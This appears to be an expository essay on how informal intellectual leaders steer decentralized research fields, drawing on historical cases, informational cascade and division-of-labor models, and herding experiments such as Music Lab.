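# How informal intellectual leadership sets research agendas in decentralized scientific fields

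## What informal leadership is and how its influence can be tested

Informal intellectual leadership means influencing what other researchers work on through reputation, arguments and example rather than through an office, a budget or the power to hire. It matters most in decentralized fields, where no person or body can assign problems to most of the researchers. Much of academic science is decentralized in this way. Its researchers could in principle spread out over a great many questions, but they often gather on a few, sometimes soon after a respected colleague has published an essay or a list of problems.

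Neuroscientists' turn to the study of consciousness is a good example. In 1990 Francis Crick, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch tried to interest their colleagues in the subject, which most of them avoided. In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, Crick and Koch (1990) remarked that most work on the mind and brain made no reference to consciousness. They thought this was partly because behaviorism, a school of psychology, had ruled out talk of inner experience, and partly because most researchers could see no useful way to study consciousness.

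Crick and Koch made the problem smaller by declining to define consciousness and setting aside what it is for and whether one person's red looks like another's. They proposed to begin with visual awareness, because the visual system is fairly similar in humans and the higher primates and experimenters already knew a good deal about it. That left four questions about the neurons whose activity goes with being conscious of something: where they are, whether they are of a particular type, what is special about their connections, and what is special about the way they fire. They tentatively answered the last question by suggesting that neurons responding to the same object fire in step, probably 40 to 70 times a second.

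Neither man could make anyone outside his own laboratory study consciousness. Crick later told Times Higher Education that until very recently young scientists had felt that such a controversial question might damage their reputations. Yet the number of neuroscientists with funding to study consciousness grew after 1990, according to *Electromagnetism's Bridge Across the Explanatory Gap*, and the field eventually acquired its own journals. Seth, He and Hohwy (2015) introduced one of them in *Editorial*, where they wrote that the 1990 paper "with hindsight marked the rebirth of consciousness science", though it is harder to say whether the paper caused that rebirth.

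### Formal power and informal influence

A funder can choose which topics to pay for, an editor can refuse papers on a topic, and an employer can create a post in it. These formal powers move researchers without persuading anybody. The sociologist Barber gives examples in *The functions and dysfunctions of "fashion" in science*. The United States government's yearly budget for oceanography rose from $10 million to $123 million in about a decade, and the field became fashionable. In nineteenth-century Germany, 26 scientists received their first chairs in physiology between 1855 and 1874. After that the chairs were full, often with men who held them for thirty or forty years, and only nine more scientists got one in the next two decades. Historians' counts of German discoveries in physiology fell from 321 in the first period to 232 in the second, while chairs multiplied in hygiene and psychiatry.

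A research agenda is a set of problems, with reasons for working on them and usually preferred methods. A direction is one line of research among those a field could pursue. Many leaders have both formal and informal influence. The famous author of an essay may also run a laboratory, supervise students and sit on the panels that award grants. Nor does a formal position settle who sets the agenda. *How research agendas are framed* (O'Kane, Mangematin and colleagues, 2024) followed two New Zealand research teams for seven years and found that a visionary leader dictated the agenda in one, while the members of the other argued it out among themselves. The overlap between formal and informal influence makes informal leadership hard to measure. If a topic grows after a well-known scientist recommends it, some of the new papers may come from that scientist's own students and grants, and those papers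 are not evidence that the argument persuaded anyone.

### What leaders write

Leaders who cannot give orders often publish essays or agenda documents. An essay argues for a view of where a field stands or where it has gone wrong, and it may not name a particular problem. An agenda document tells a field which problems to work on and why. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, have produced many of these. A priority list is an agenda document that lists problems or questions, often compiled by a group.

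A researcher deciding what to do next needs a reason to think a problem matters, a version of it definite enough to start on, and some signal that other people will care about the result. Essays are usually best at giving reasons, while longer agenda documents tend to define problems more fully. A priority list may give each item only a line, but it carries a signal because several people have signed it. The paper by Crick and Koch supplied all three. It argued that studying the brain from outside, by varying inputs and recording outputs, could never yield a unique explanation, so the answer had to come from neurons. Its four questions gave researchers a definite problem. The signal came largely from Crick himself. The same questions from an unknown author would probably not have made anyone feel safer working on them, but with Crick involved, Times Higher Education reported, the field gained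 scientific credibility "by the mere fact of his participation".

### Invisible colleges

This kind of reputation spreads through personal acquaintance as well as print. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price described "invisible colleges", unofficial groups of up to about a hundred scientists who keep up with one another's work. According to Harvey's *Invisible college* (2012), Price thought these groups had formed because the literature had grown too large for anyone to read. Members sent each other papers before publication and met on a circuit of research centers and summer schools. They gave one another prestige, and Price believed they were more loyal to the group than to the institutions that paid them.

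Price was something of an informal leader himself. In *How Scientists Communicate* (1989), Diana Crane recalled that he encouraged sociologists to study the subject by inviting several young researchers, including her, to a small conference in his office at Yale. She later surveyed 102 authors in a mathematics specialty and 221 in rural sociology, combining questionnaires with publication data, and reported the results in *Invisible Colleges* (1972).

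In an earlier paper from the rural sociology work, Crane asked scientists who had published on the spread of farming innovations to name the people with whom they had various ties, such as collaborators and thesis directors. The answers can be written as a table *A*, with a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if scientist *i* named scientist *j* and a 0 if not. Multiplying the table by itself gives *A*², whose entries count the two-step links from *i* to *j* through somebody else, and further multiplication counts longer chains. Crane could then see which scientists were linked, directly or through others, including people who had never met.

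The respondents named people outside the research area about as often as people inside it, so the area was far from closed. But only one outsider received more than ten mentions, according to a blog summary of the paper, *Diana Crane* (2011). Inside the area, eight scientists had written more than ten papers each, while 86 had written fewer than four and then left. A tie to even one of the most productive scientists brought a less productive colleague into a large network of communication and influence. In the 1972 book, which Harvey quotes at length, Crane concluded that a few people in each area recruited and influenced the rest, linked separate groups of collaborators, and brought in ideas from other areas. Crane suggested that agreement on how to approach a subject might begin with those few and spread to the rest.

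The survey supports the claim about links better than the claim about influence. People name productive scientists partly because those scientists wrote much of the literature, and being named does not show that anybody changed topic. Crane later described the model as "highly speculative" and acknowledged that the data were limited and came from a single point in time. In *Beyond Invisible Colleges*, Chubin (1985) reports Warren Hagstrom's objections that Crane said almost nothing about the intellectual content of either specialty, and that straight lines or simple exponential curves fitted most of the growth data as well as the S-shaped curve Crane took as a sign of ideas spreading from person to person. In *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques*, Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer (1969) reported that about a third of the innovations in a sociological problem area appeared when only 5 percent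 of its eventual authors had published. This result is consistent with the influence of early leaders, but it is equally consistent with easy discoveries coming first, whoever is working in the area.

Researchers at less prestigious departments don't always copy those at elite ones, either. Yan, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Vogue in American Sociology (2011-2020)*, analyzed the abstracts of 4,747 doctoral dissertations from 114 American sociology departments, tracking pairs of words as they moved from the margins of the discipline's vocabulary to its center. The fashionable terms circulated mainly among the core departments, while peripheral departments developed their own specialties. If elite departments set the fashion for the whole field, the peripheral ones should have picked up the same terms. Applied subjects such as crime and health, which sociologists regard as less prestigious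 than theory, did the most to drive new trends. The study covers departments rather than individual leaders, but it suggests that a high ranking isn't enough to show influence.

### Caused, foreseen or relabelled

When work on a topic grows after an agenda document appears, the document may have caused the growth by leading people to take up a problem they would otherwise have left alone. Its author may instead have foreseen the growth because a new instrument or source of money was already drawing people in. Or researchers may have relabelled work they would have done anyway, once the new name had become respectable or easier to fund. All three explanations can be partly true of the same document.

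Dates alone cannot show whether a document caused a change in research, predicted it, or only gave existing work a new name. Growth that began before publication counts against the document as the cause, but growth that began afterwards is also consistent with an author who had good foresight. A better test compares the problems the document named with similar problems it left out, which the same instruments and money should also have helped. If both grew equally, the author probably foresaw the change. If only the named problems grew, and grew most among people who had read the document or knew its author, the case for causation is much stronger. Detecting relabelling requires checking who is doing the work and how, because a keyword search overstates the change when the same people run the same experiments under a new heading.

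The strongest evidence comes from natural experiments, in which an event outside the researchers' control changes one thing in some fields but not in similar ones, so the two can be compared. One such event is the unexpected death of a leading scientist. *The Invisible College* (2021), a chapter in a textbook on the science of science, uses studies of these deaths to show how much colleagues depend on one another. Documents rarely allow such a clear comparison because authors choose when to publish and what to recommend.

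The consciousness case shows how hard it can be to separate the explanations. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, agree that Crick and Koch's papers stirred up enthusiasm, but they regard today's field as a continuation of much older research. In the 1960s and 1970s, neuropsychologists were already studying patients with blindsight, who respond correctly to things they deny seeing, and patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. Most of that work also focused on vision, for much the same reason Crick and Koch later gave. Leading researchers had attended conferences on consciousness and the brain since the 1950s. Crick and Koch themselves noted that several books on consciousness had come out in the preceding few years, which suggests that interest was already rising.

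So the 1990 paper introduced neither the topic of consciousness nor the focus on vision. Its most plausible effect was to let neuroscientists study consciousness without embarrassment. That would matter a good deal, though the evidence for it is mostly recollections. A firmer answer would require tracing the people who published on consciousness during the 1990s and counting how many came from unrelated subjects and how many had already been doing similar experiments.

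Influence is even harder to test when the research goes by a new name. In 1959 Herbert Hyman published a book urging political scientists to study how people form their politics while growing up. According to *Intellectual Fads in Political Science*, hundreds of articles and dozens of books on "political socialization" followed within two decades, and by 1968 the American Political Science Association's directory listed it as a subdivision, though the term had hardly existed ten years earlier. This growth is not enough to show that the book caused new research, because a count of works that use a new term necessarily starts near zero and will rise steeply whether the term has attracted new research or only renamed some of the old.

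Research funding can produce the same growth curve. Crane studied rural sociologists who researched how new farming methods spread, and explained the growth of such areas largely by contact among researchers. Barber quotes Everett Rogers, a leading researcher on the same subject, who instead attributed its expansion since the mid-1950s to the practical importance of the findings and to research money from state agricultural stations and the federal Department of Agriculture. The two explanations are compatible, since funding may have paid for the work while a few central people decided what it looked like, but a growth curve can't show how much each contributed.

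### Herding and justified convergence

Even when a leader caused researchers to gather on a topic, they may have been right to follow. Herding differs from justified convergence in the followers' reasons. Researchers herd when they choose a direction because others chose it, against or without their own judgement of its merits. In justified convergence, each researcher has good reason to choose the same direction, and those reasons can include the benefits of shared tools and results. Someone who joins a crowded topic because the people there have built good software and will check the results is responding sensibly to what others do.

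Paper counts show which direction researchers chose, but not why. Imagine a hundred researchers choosing between directions A and B. In one field, eighty of them examine both and independently conclude that A is better. In another, three famous people pick A and seventy-seven others follow without looking hard at B. An analyst counting papers would find the same eighty-to-twenty split in both fields. The second pattern can arise without laziness, through an informational cascade, in which each person sensibly copies earlier choices and ignores what they privately know, so that later choices add no information. Cumulative advantage, in which early attention brings more attention whatever the merit of the work, skews the counts in the same way.

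Barber noticed that scientists readily dismissed growth they disliked as "fashion." One critic attributed the boom in research on small groups to social scientists' political timidity about bigger questions. Barber pointed instead to new concepts and methods for studying small groups, which would have attracted people whatever their politics. Another scientist told an interviewer about a method for separating fats that lay unused in a German journal from 1942 until a Californian researcher took it up years later, after which everybody seemed to want it. "Guess it's just science following fashion," the scientist said. That may be true, but the method may instead have spread because the Californian had shown that it worked.

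To tell which, we would want to know what followers thought of the method before they saw others using it, or what they would have chosen if they had never seen this. Experimenters can find out by hiding other people's choices from some participants. Historians have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether people left a topic when its results turned out badly, or whether they could give their own reasons for working on it. Barber suggested looking at who joins, since a topic that draws established scientists away from good work elsewhere differs from one that fills up with students looking for a dissertation subject.

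Counts also do not show which directions are neglected. A direction is neglected if it gets less effort than its expected value warrants, by a stated standard. The twenty researchers working on B may be far too few or more than enough, depending on how likely B is to succeed and how much its success would matter. The scientists Barber quoted complained that fashionable subjects were drawing talent and money away from others, but they did not say how much each subject should have had.

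## Models of why researchers follow a lead and what it costs

In a formal model, the modeler decides what each researcher knows and works out what they will do, which avoids the historian's difficulty of not knowing what researchers thought before they chose. The modeler can also compare the field's choice with the one its members would have made if they had pooled their knowledge. Economists have mostly used such models to study when sensible people will copy one another, while philosophers of science have used them to study how many researchers ought to pursue each direction.

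### How a cascade starts

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, explained the basic idea with a choice between two restaurants. A hundred people arrive one at a time. They all initially think restaurant A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one, and each has a private, equally reliable tip. Ninety-nine of the tips favor B, but the one person with a tip for A arrives first and chooses A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A. Her own tip for B cancels it out, so she follows the initial odds and also picks A. She would have picked A whatever her tip had been, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons the same way she did. All hundred eat at A, even though their tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

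The second person does the best she can for herself, but by ignoring her tip she deprives the other ninety-eight of it. Banerjee called this loss the "herd externality", and said that academics who choose a topic because it is currently "hot" may behave the same way.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) reached the same idea independently in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, and their version is easy to work through with numbers. Suppose a field has to choose between directions A and B, which look equally good at first, and A is better. Researchers choose in turn. Each has a private signal, perhaps from a pilot study, that points to the better direction 70 percent of the time. Each can see what earlier researchers chose, but not why. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced flips a coin.

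The first researcher follows her signal, so she picks A with probability 0.7. The second can infer her signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two cancel and he flips a coin. The chance that both pick A is therefore 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½), or 0.595, and the chance that both pick B is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½), or 0.195. They split in the remaining 21 percent of cases, and the third researcher then chooses as if nobody had chosen yet.

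Suppose instead that the first two researchers both picked B, and the third researcher's signal points to A. She knows that the first researcher's signal pointed to B and that the second's probably did too, although he may have flipped a coin. She should therefore put the chance that B is the better direction at about 57 percent, so she ignores her own signal and picks B. The fourth researcher learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position, as is everyone after that. The result is an informational cascade in which they all pick B, in this case the wrong direction.

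Each fresh start sets off the right cascade with probability 0.595 and the wrong one with probability 0.195, so the field ends up wrong with probability 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25 percent. More generally, if each signal is right with probability *p*, the field ends up right with probability *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]. Cascades also start quickly. After ten researchers, the chance that none has begun is 0.04 percent. Once one has begun, another thousand researchers would add no information.

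The field is therefore right about 75 percent of the time, only slightly better than one researcher relying only on her own signal. Its members together hold enough information to do far better, since a majority vote of just 11 independent signals would be right about 92 percent of the time.

When there are only two directions, people in a wrong cascade can still see the right one. Banerjee's full model has a continuous range of options, only one of which is any good, and the right one may never be tried. Only some people have a signal, and those without one copy somebody else, which can start a herd. If half the people have signals and half of those signals are right, there is a one in three chance that nobody ever picks the right option, however many people take part. If they all chose without looking at each other, someone in a large enough population would be sure to find it.

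Bikhchandani and colleagues thought that medicine showed signs of such cascades. Surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children without good evidence that most of them needed it. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate of tonsillectomy and others had three times the national rate, and only differences in medical opinion seemed to explain the variation. One would expect such variation if a few early choices had set the practice in each place, but local training or local authority could also have produced it. The example is therefore only suggestive, and experiments offer a more direct test.

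### When a leader chooses first

A respected leader can be modeled as a first researcher whose signal is right 80 percent of the time, while everyone else's is still right 70 percent of the time. If the leader picks A, a second researcher whose own signal points to B should still think A is more likely to be right, by 63 percent to 37. She therefore follows the leader, and so does everyone else. The field is then right 80 percent of the time, exactly as often as the leader, however many people join.

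That is better than the 75 percent it reached without a leader, so the followers are acting sensibly. But they are also wasting a lot of information. Just five ordinary researchers voting independently would be right 84 percent of the time, more often than the leader.

A leader who knows only slightly more than everyone else does the most harm. If the leader, who is the first researcher to choose, has a signal that is right 71 percent of the time, the others still do best to follow, and the field is also right only 71 percent of the time. If the leader's signal were right 69 percent of the time, the second researcher would trust his own, the third could learn from both, and the field would end up right about 80 percent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that, in general, everyone from the third person onwards is better off when the first is slightly less well informed than the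 others rather than slightly better informed.

The timing of the leader's choice also matters. A well-informed person who chooses late can break a wrong cascade, because she has more reason than the others to trust her own signal. A field might therefore do best if its most knowledgeable members spoke last, though Bikhchandani and colleagues found it hard to see how this would happen by itself. If waiting has drawbacks, the best-informed person has the least to gain from waiting to see what others do. Banerjee proposed a similar remedy, preventing the first several people from seeing each other's choices and then showing all of those choices to everyone else. A group does something like this when it polls its members separately before compiling a priority list, whereas an eminent scientist who publishes an essay before anyone else has spoken does the opposite.

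Bikhchandani and colleagues expected scientific theories to spread in this way. Most physicists cannot examine the evidence for every major theory, so they have to accept many of their colleagues' verdicts without checking the arguments. Whether a theory is adopted should therefore depend partly on the reputations of its early adopters. By the same reasoning, anyone who wants to change a community's behavior should begin by persuading its leaders. Bikhchandani and colleagues cited studies in which rural development projects succeeded more often when they worked through community leaders.

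Researchers may also follow a lead for reasons that have little to do with learning from others. In *Communication Norms and the Collective Cognitive Performance of 'Invisible Colleges'* (David 1997), a scientist who has to interpret an experimental result can protect her reputation by siding with the colleagues she deals with most. David modeled a research community as a network in which beliefs spread between neighbors. The community eventually agrees, but which belief it settles on depends on accidents of who influenced whom, so David did not treat agreement alone as proof that a claim was valid. *Modeling herding behavior and its risks* (Weisberg 2013) traced herding to scientists' reluctance to take risks in their research. In Weisberg's simulations, paying people to take more risks improved the community's progress by a small but significant amount.

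### Why cascades break easily

A researcher in a cascade has little reason to be confident. In the example with 70 percent signals, someone who sees a thousand people working on B should be only about 75 percent sure that B is better, because only two of those thousand choices carried any information. Suppose somebody then publishes a test of B that is right just 60 percent of the time, and B fails it. The test is weaker evidence than any one researcher's private signal, but it is enough to make the next researcher use her own signal.

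Occasional public evidence can therefore make a field much more likely to end up in the right cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated what happens when each private signal is right 75 percent of the time and a signal of the same quality occasionally becomes public. With no public signals, a field of 1,000 people is in the right cascade 81 percent of the time. With one public signal per 1,000 people on average, that rises to 86 percent, and with ten it reaches 98 percent. But weak evidence released before anybody has chosen can do harm, because it may lead the first person to ignore her own signal, and later people then lose the information her choice would have given them.

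This fragility helps distinguish a cascade from other kinds of crowd. A cascade does not get harder to break up as it grows, whereas a crowd does if its members punish dissenters or all benefit from using the same thing. If researchers abandon a popular direction after one modest negative result, they were probably copying each other. If they stay after several such results, they have some other reason, such as shared equipment, career incentives or a well-founded belief that the results are misleading. Real crowds usually mix these motives, as Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledged, so the test is rough.

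### How many researchers should follow

Even if A is the better direction, it may be a mistake for everyone to work on it. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, made this point with a fable about chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any individual the better chance, so every chemist uses them. But only model-building can reveal this particular structure, so they never find it.

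Kitcher asked how a monarch who controlled all the scientists would assign them. The monarch would want some of them to work on the less promising method as a hedge. Kitcher thought geology had benefited from such a hedge in the 1920s and 1930s. Physicists had what looked like rigorous proofs that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory of continental drift. The theory later proved broadly right.

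The size of the hedge depends on how quickly the benefit of adding people declines. Take a field of 100 researchers, and suppose that *n* of them working on direction A will solve the problem with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−*n*/20)). Each additional person raises the probability by less than the one before, and it never exceeds 0.6. For *n* researchers on direction B, the probability is 0.3(1 − e^(−*n*/20)). Either direction may succeed whether or not the other does.

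If all 100 researchers work on A, the field has a 0.60 chance of solving the problem. If 60 work on A and 40 on B, the group on A succeeds with probability 0.57 and the group on B with probability 0.26. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 0.68, which is almost the highest that any division can give. Although B is only half as promising as A, moving 40 people to it helps because they were adding only 0.03 to A's chance of success. Kitcher simplified the algebra by assuming that the two methods could not both succeed. The best division is 57 to 43 under that assumption and 63 to 37 without it.

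In a decentralized field, competition for credit can distribute researchers much as a monarch would. Suppose that when a direction succeeds, everyone working on it has an equal chance of getting the credit. Crowding then makes a direction less attractive, because more people are competing for that credit. Researchers will move from A to B until neither offers a better chance. With these numbers they stop at 72 on A and 28 on B, where each researcher has about a 0.8 percent chance of credit in either direction. The field solves the problem with probability 0.68, within half a percentage point of the best possible. Kitcher's ambitious chemists can thus do better than high-minded ones who all use the method most likely to be right.

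Now suppose a respected leader persuades everyone that B's ceiling is 0.05 when it is really 0.3. A researcher who moved to B alone would expect about a 0.2 percent chance of credit, compared with 0.6 percent for staying on A with the other 99. So nobody moves, and the field's chance of solving the problem falls back to 0.60.

| Who decides, and what they believe | Researchers on A and B | Chance of solving the problem |
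|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the more promising direction | 100 and 0 | 0.60 |
| A planner with correct estimates | 63 and 37 | 0.68 |
| Credit-seekers with correct estimates | 72 and 28 | 0.68 |
| Credit-seekers who all believe B's ceiling is 0.05 | 100 and 0 | 0.60 |
| The same, except that ten know it is 0.3 | 90 and 10 | 0.64 |

The researchers are equally ambitious in both cases and only their belief about B has changed, so the loss comes from the shared belief rather than from competition for credit. But competition doesn't protect them from the mistake. A planner who also believed the figure of 0.05 would still put about 17 people on B as a hedge, while credit-seekers all leave B once they estimate its ceiling at less than about 0.12. If just ten researchers keep the correct estimate, all ten earn more credit by working on B, and the field recovers about half of what it had lost.

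Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applied similar reasoning to an actual institution, the priority rule. Under this rule, nearly all the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first, even if a rival is only a week behind. Strevens argued that the rule suits problems where a second solution adds little to the first. It keeps researchers from all joining the most promising program, because each has to weigh the program's chance of success against the credit she can expect from it.

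Strevens's later paper *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) examines how this can go wrong. If scientists share a bias towards one kind of program, the falling share of credit slows the rush into it, but the program still ends up with more people than its merits warrant. Strevens also remarks that grant agencies steer scientists towards neglected areas, but have minuscule power compared with an imaginary planner who could assign everybody.

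Equal shares of credit are also an idealization. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider 2021), credit depends on whom each scientist happens to hear about. For example, James Sakoda published a computer model of segregation before Thomas Schelling did, but most social scientists know it as the Schelling model, partly because Schelling later wrote a widely read book. Using a simple model, Rubin and Schneider found that well-connected scientists can gain credit while others who made the same discovery lose it, and that this can move scientists away from the best division of effort. A newcomer who expects a famous latecomer to get the credit for B has less reason to start on B.

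### When convergence is the right choice

All of these calculations assume that the first few people on a direction are the most useful, which is often untrue. A new direction may need a shared instrument, a common dataset or a set of agreed measurements before anyone can get far. Kitcher therefore also considered directions where progress is slow until enough people have joined, then speeds up and later levels off.

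In such a field, splitting up can lower the chance of success. Suppose the ceilings are still 0.6 and 0.3, but a direction needs all 100 researchers to reach its ceiling and makes little progress with a few. Under the curve that Kitcher used, putting everyone on A gives a 0.60 chance of success, while the 60 to 40 split, which was close to ideal before, gives only 0.45. Convergence on A would therefore be justified, even though it might look like herding.

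Shared tools create the same pressure. Once many people use a piece of software, it gets better documentation and more bug reports, and newcomers can compare their results with more published work. Banerjee found that when people gain enough from doing what others do, they all make the same choice. These benefits go to whichever direction gets ahead first, which may not be the one with the most potential.

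Leaders can be especially useful here because they can get people to move together. Suppose that each direction now needs 40 researchers to reach its ceiling, and that all 100 are on A. One researcher who left for B would have about a tenth of her previous chance of credit, so nobody leaves. If 20 leave together, each of them has a better chance than before, and others then have reason to join until about 29 people are on B. Kitcher noticed this problem and suggested that laboratory directors could use their formal power to solve it, since their students move when they do. But an essay could have the same effect, without its author employing anyone, if it convinced each of 20 people that the other 19 were about to start on B.

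A leader who draws the last few dissenters into a crowded direction may therefore leave the field without an alternative if that direction fails, while one who gathers enough people to make a neglected direction workable may create an alternative. The effect depends on how returns grow with effort, which researchers rarely know in advance.

### Learning from results as well as choices

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made the best-known case for leaving scientists to coordinate themselves. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he imagined a group of helpers who have to finish a huge jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. He argued that they should work on one puzzle in full view of each other, so that whenever somebody fits a piece, everyone else can look for the next move it makes possible. Giving each helper a separate copy of the puzzle would not speed things up. Giving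 orders from the center would not help either, because no one person could foresee all the steps that each new piece would open up.

Polanyi thought that scientists coordinate by each choosing problems in light of what others have just found, which he called mutual adjustment. It produces a joint result that nobody planned, much as buyers and sellers do when they respond to prices in a market. He still thought that scientists were subject to authority, since they judge each other's work by its plausibility, importance and originality. Judging plausibility pushes people towards accepted views, while rewarding originality encourages them to depart from those views. No scientist can judge all of science, but each can judge work in neighboring areas, and these areas overlap enough to cover the whole.

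In Polanyi's jigsaw, helpers can see whether a piece fits, whereas the diners in Banerjee's restaurant example see only where other people went. Polanyi's argument is convincing for research where good work is quickly recognizable. It is much weaker where researchers can see which problems their colleagues have chosen but will not know for years whether the choice was a good one. Bikhchandani and colleagues made a similar comparison between seeing only earlier people's actions and seeing their signals as well. When the signals are visible, each new one adds to what everyone knows, and a long enough run of contrary evidence will change the crowd's choice.

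Researchers who see each other's results can still settle on the worse method. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) simulates scientists choosing between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new one, whose success rate they do not. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better to them, then revises their opinion using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. Scientists who give up on the new method stop producing evidence about it, so if they all give up on it when it is in fact better, the mistake becomes permanent.

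A run of bad luck can lead a whole field to abandon a better method. Suppose the established method works half the time and the new one works 60 percent of the time. Ten trials of the new method still have a 17 percent chance of producing four or fewer successes, which would make it look worse than the old one. If the whole field hears about those trials at once and has little other evidence, everyone may drop the new method together. If news travels slowly, someone who has not heard will keep testing it, and her results may correct the first ones. In Zollman's simulations, communities whose members knew less about each other's results were sometimes more reliable, but they took longer to settle on an answer.

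*Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* defines transient diversity as a period in which a community explores rival theories for long enough to identify the best one and converge on it. Zollman developed the idea in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). Sparse communication can produce such a period, as can strong initial opinions that scientists give up slowly. A community with both may stay divided for too long.

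Zollman's historical example was research into the cause of stomach ulcers. Some doctors had long suspected bacteria, but in 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients failed to find any in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. The 1954 study was influential because it was large and everybody knew about it. A leader whose results the whole field reads may have much the same effect as dense communication, since everyone reacts to the same evidence at the same time.

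Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's models with different settings and found that sparse communication helped only when the problem was hard, either because the two methods were nearly equal or because there were few scientists who each ran few trials. With more people or more data, an unlucky run of results no longer misled the whole group, and full communication did at least as well and worked faster. Rosenstock and colleagues called reducing contact "a robustly poor recommendation", since a real community usually cannot tell which settings describe it. Their criticism does not dispute the value of trying several directions, but there are better ways to get that variety than keeping scientists ignorant of each other's results.

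One alternative is for researchers to use different strategies. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists searching among many possible approaches, some more fruitful than others. Followers chose approaches that had already worked well for others, while mavericks avoided any that had been tried. The mavericks' discoveries made the followers more productive, and Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture would be ideal in many areas of research. On this view, a field can have many followers as long as some researchers are willing to ignore its leaders.

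### Where real fields differ from the models

Leaders in real fields usually give reasons for their choices, whereas people in a cascade see only the choice. An essay or agenda document can set out the leader's evidence. If readers combine that evidence with their own, the leader adds information to the field and no cascade needs to start. If they mostly notice who wrote the document, they are in the same position as the diners outside the restaurant. The same text can persuade some readers and lead others to herd, which is one reason it is hard to tell persuasion from herding.

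Researchers also have more choices than the models allow. They can spend a fifth of their time on B, or start on A and leave after a year. Banerjee showed that if people can adjust their choices finely enough, each choice reveals the information behind it, and the group eventually reaches the right answer. Cascades occur only when choices are too coarse to reveal what people know. Taking a job in a laboratory or picking a dissertation topic is a coarse choice, so students may be more prone to cascades than established scientists who can run a small project on the side. Researchers also differ in their skills and interests, which gives them reasons to choose differently and makes other people's choices a less useful guide.

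Some of the models' assumptions are too favorable to independent judgment. The majority vote of 11 signals is right 92 percent of the time only if the signals are independent. Researchers who trained in the same departments and read the same journals tend to make the same mistakes, so polling 11 of them may be little better than asking one. The calculations about dividing effort also assume that everyone knows each direction's chance of success. Kitcher defended this assumption as an idealization of scientists' rough sense of whether a method has too many people or too few, but an influential leader can alter that sense.

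The most important assumption is that nobody learns how a choice turned out until everyone has chosen. In practice, results come in along the way, and they can reveal a bad choice whatever the leader said. Bikhchandani and colleagues described a New Mexico village where 84 growers could plant a new hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old variety. None used it in 1945, and 60 percent did by 1947. By 1949 only 3 percent still did, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. Growers can taste their corn after a single harvest, but researchers may have to wait a decade to find out whether a direction was worth pursuing. Until then, they have little to go on except their own judgment and each other's choices.

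## Experiments on how visible choices steer attention

Experimenters can test whether people follow early choices as the models predict, although most of the experiments below use balls, songs or gems instead of research topics.

### Guessing the urn

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, by the economists Anderson and Holt (1997), reports the best-known laboratory test of informational cascades. In the basic version, urn A held two light balls and one dark one, and urn B held two dark balls and one light one. The experimenters picked an urn at random without saying which. Six students then took turns drawing a ball privately, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it came from. A correct guess earned $2.

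Each ball indicates the correct urn two-thirds of the time. As in the models, a student who hears two guesses of A should guess A even if her own ball is dark. Across two versions of the task, cascades formed in 87 of the 122 rounds where they were possible, or 71 percent. Some settled on the wrong urn. In theory, about one in five cascades in the basic version should do so if students trust their own ball when the evidence is balanced, because two misleading balls in a row are a quarter as likely as two accurate ones.

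The students may not have reasoned as the theory assumes. Once two people have guessed A, the next student has a 60 percent chance of drawing a light ball, and if she draws one, she will guess A even if she has ignored everyone else. Only students whose ball contradicts the earlier guesses reveal whether they are following the crowd. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested the theory's account of reasoning and found little support for it. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better.

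People who trust their own signals help the group, because they keep adding information. If researchers do the same, cascades in science will be rarer than the models predict.

### One market, eight histories

The urn task has a right answer and only two options. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied a more open-ended choice in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 participants, most of them from a site popular with teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. After rating a song from one to five stars, they could download it for free.

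A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, and drew its visitors from the same population. Any large differences between the worlds therefore had to come from who happened to arrive early and what they liked.

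Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference in download share across all pairs of songs, divided by twice the average share. It is 0 if all the songs are equally popular and close to 1 if a single song gets every download. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts.

The hits also differed from world to world. The best songs, judged by their popularity among people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In the first of the experiment's two runs, songs appeared in random order with their counts beside them. In the second, the website ranked them by downloads, and both inequality and unpredictability increased.

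Within any one world, participants seemed to agree about which songs were good, so the hits would have looked predictable in retrospect. Historians of science can observe only one world. Once a topic has become popular, they can easily attribute its success to its merits, but they cannot check whether it would have succeeded in another.

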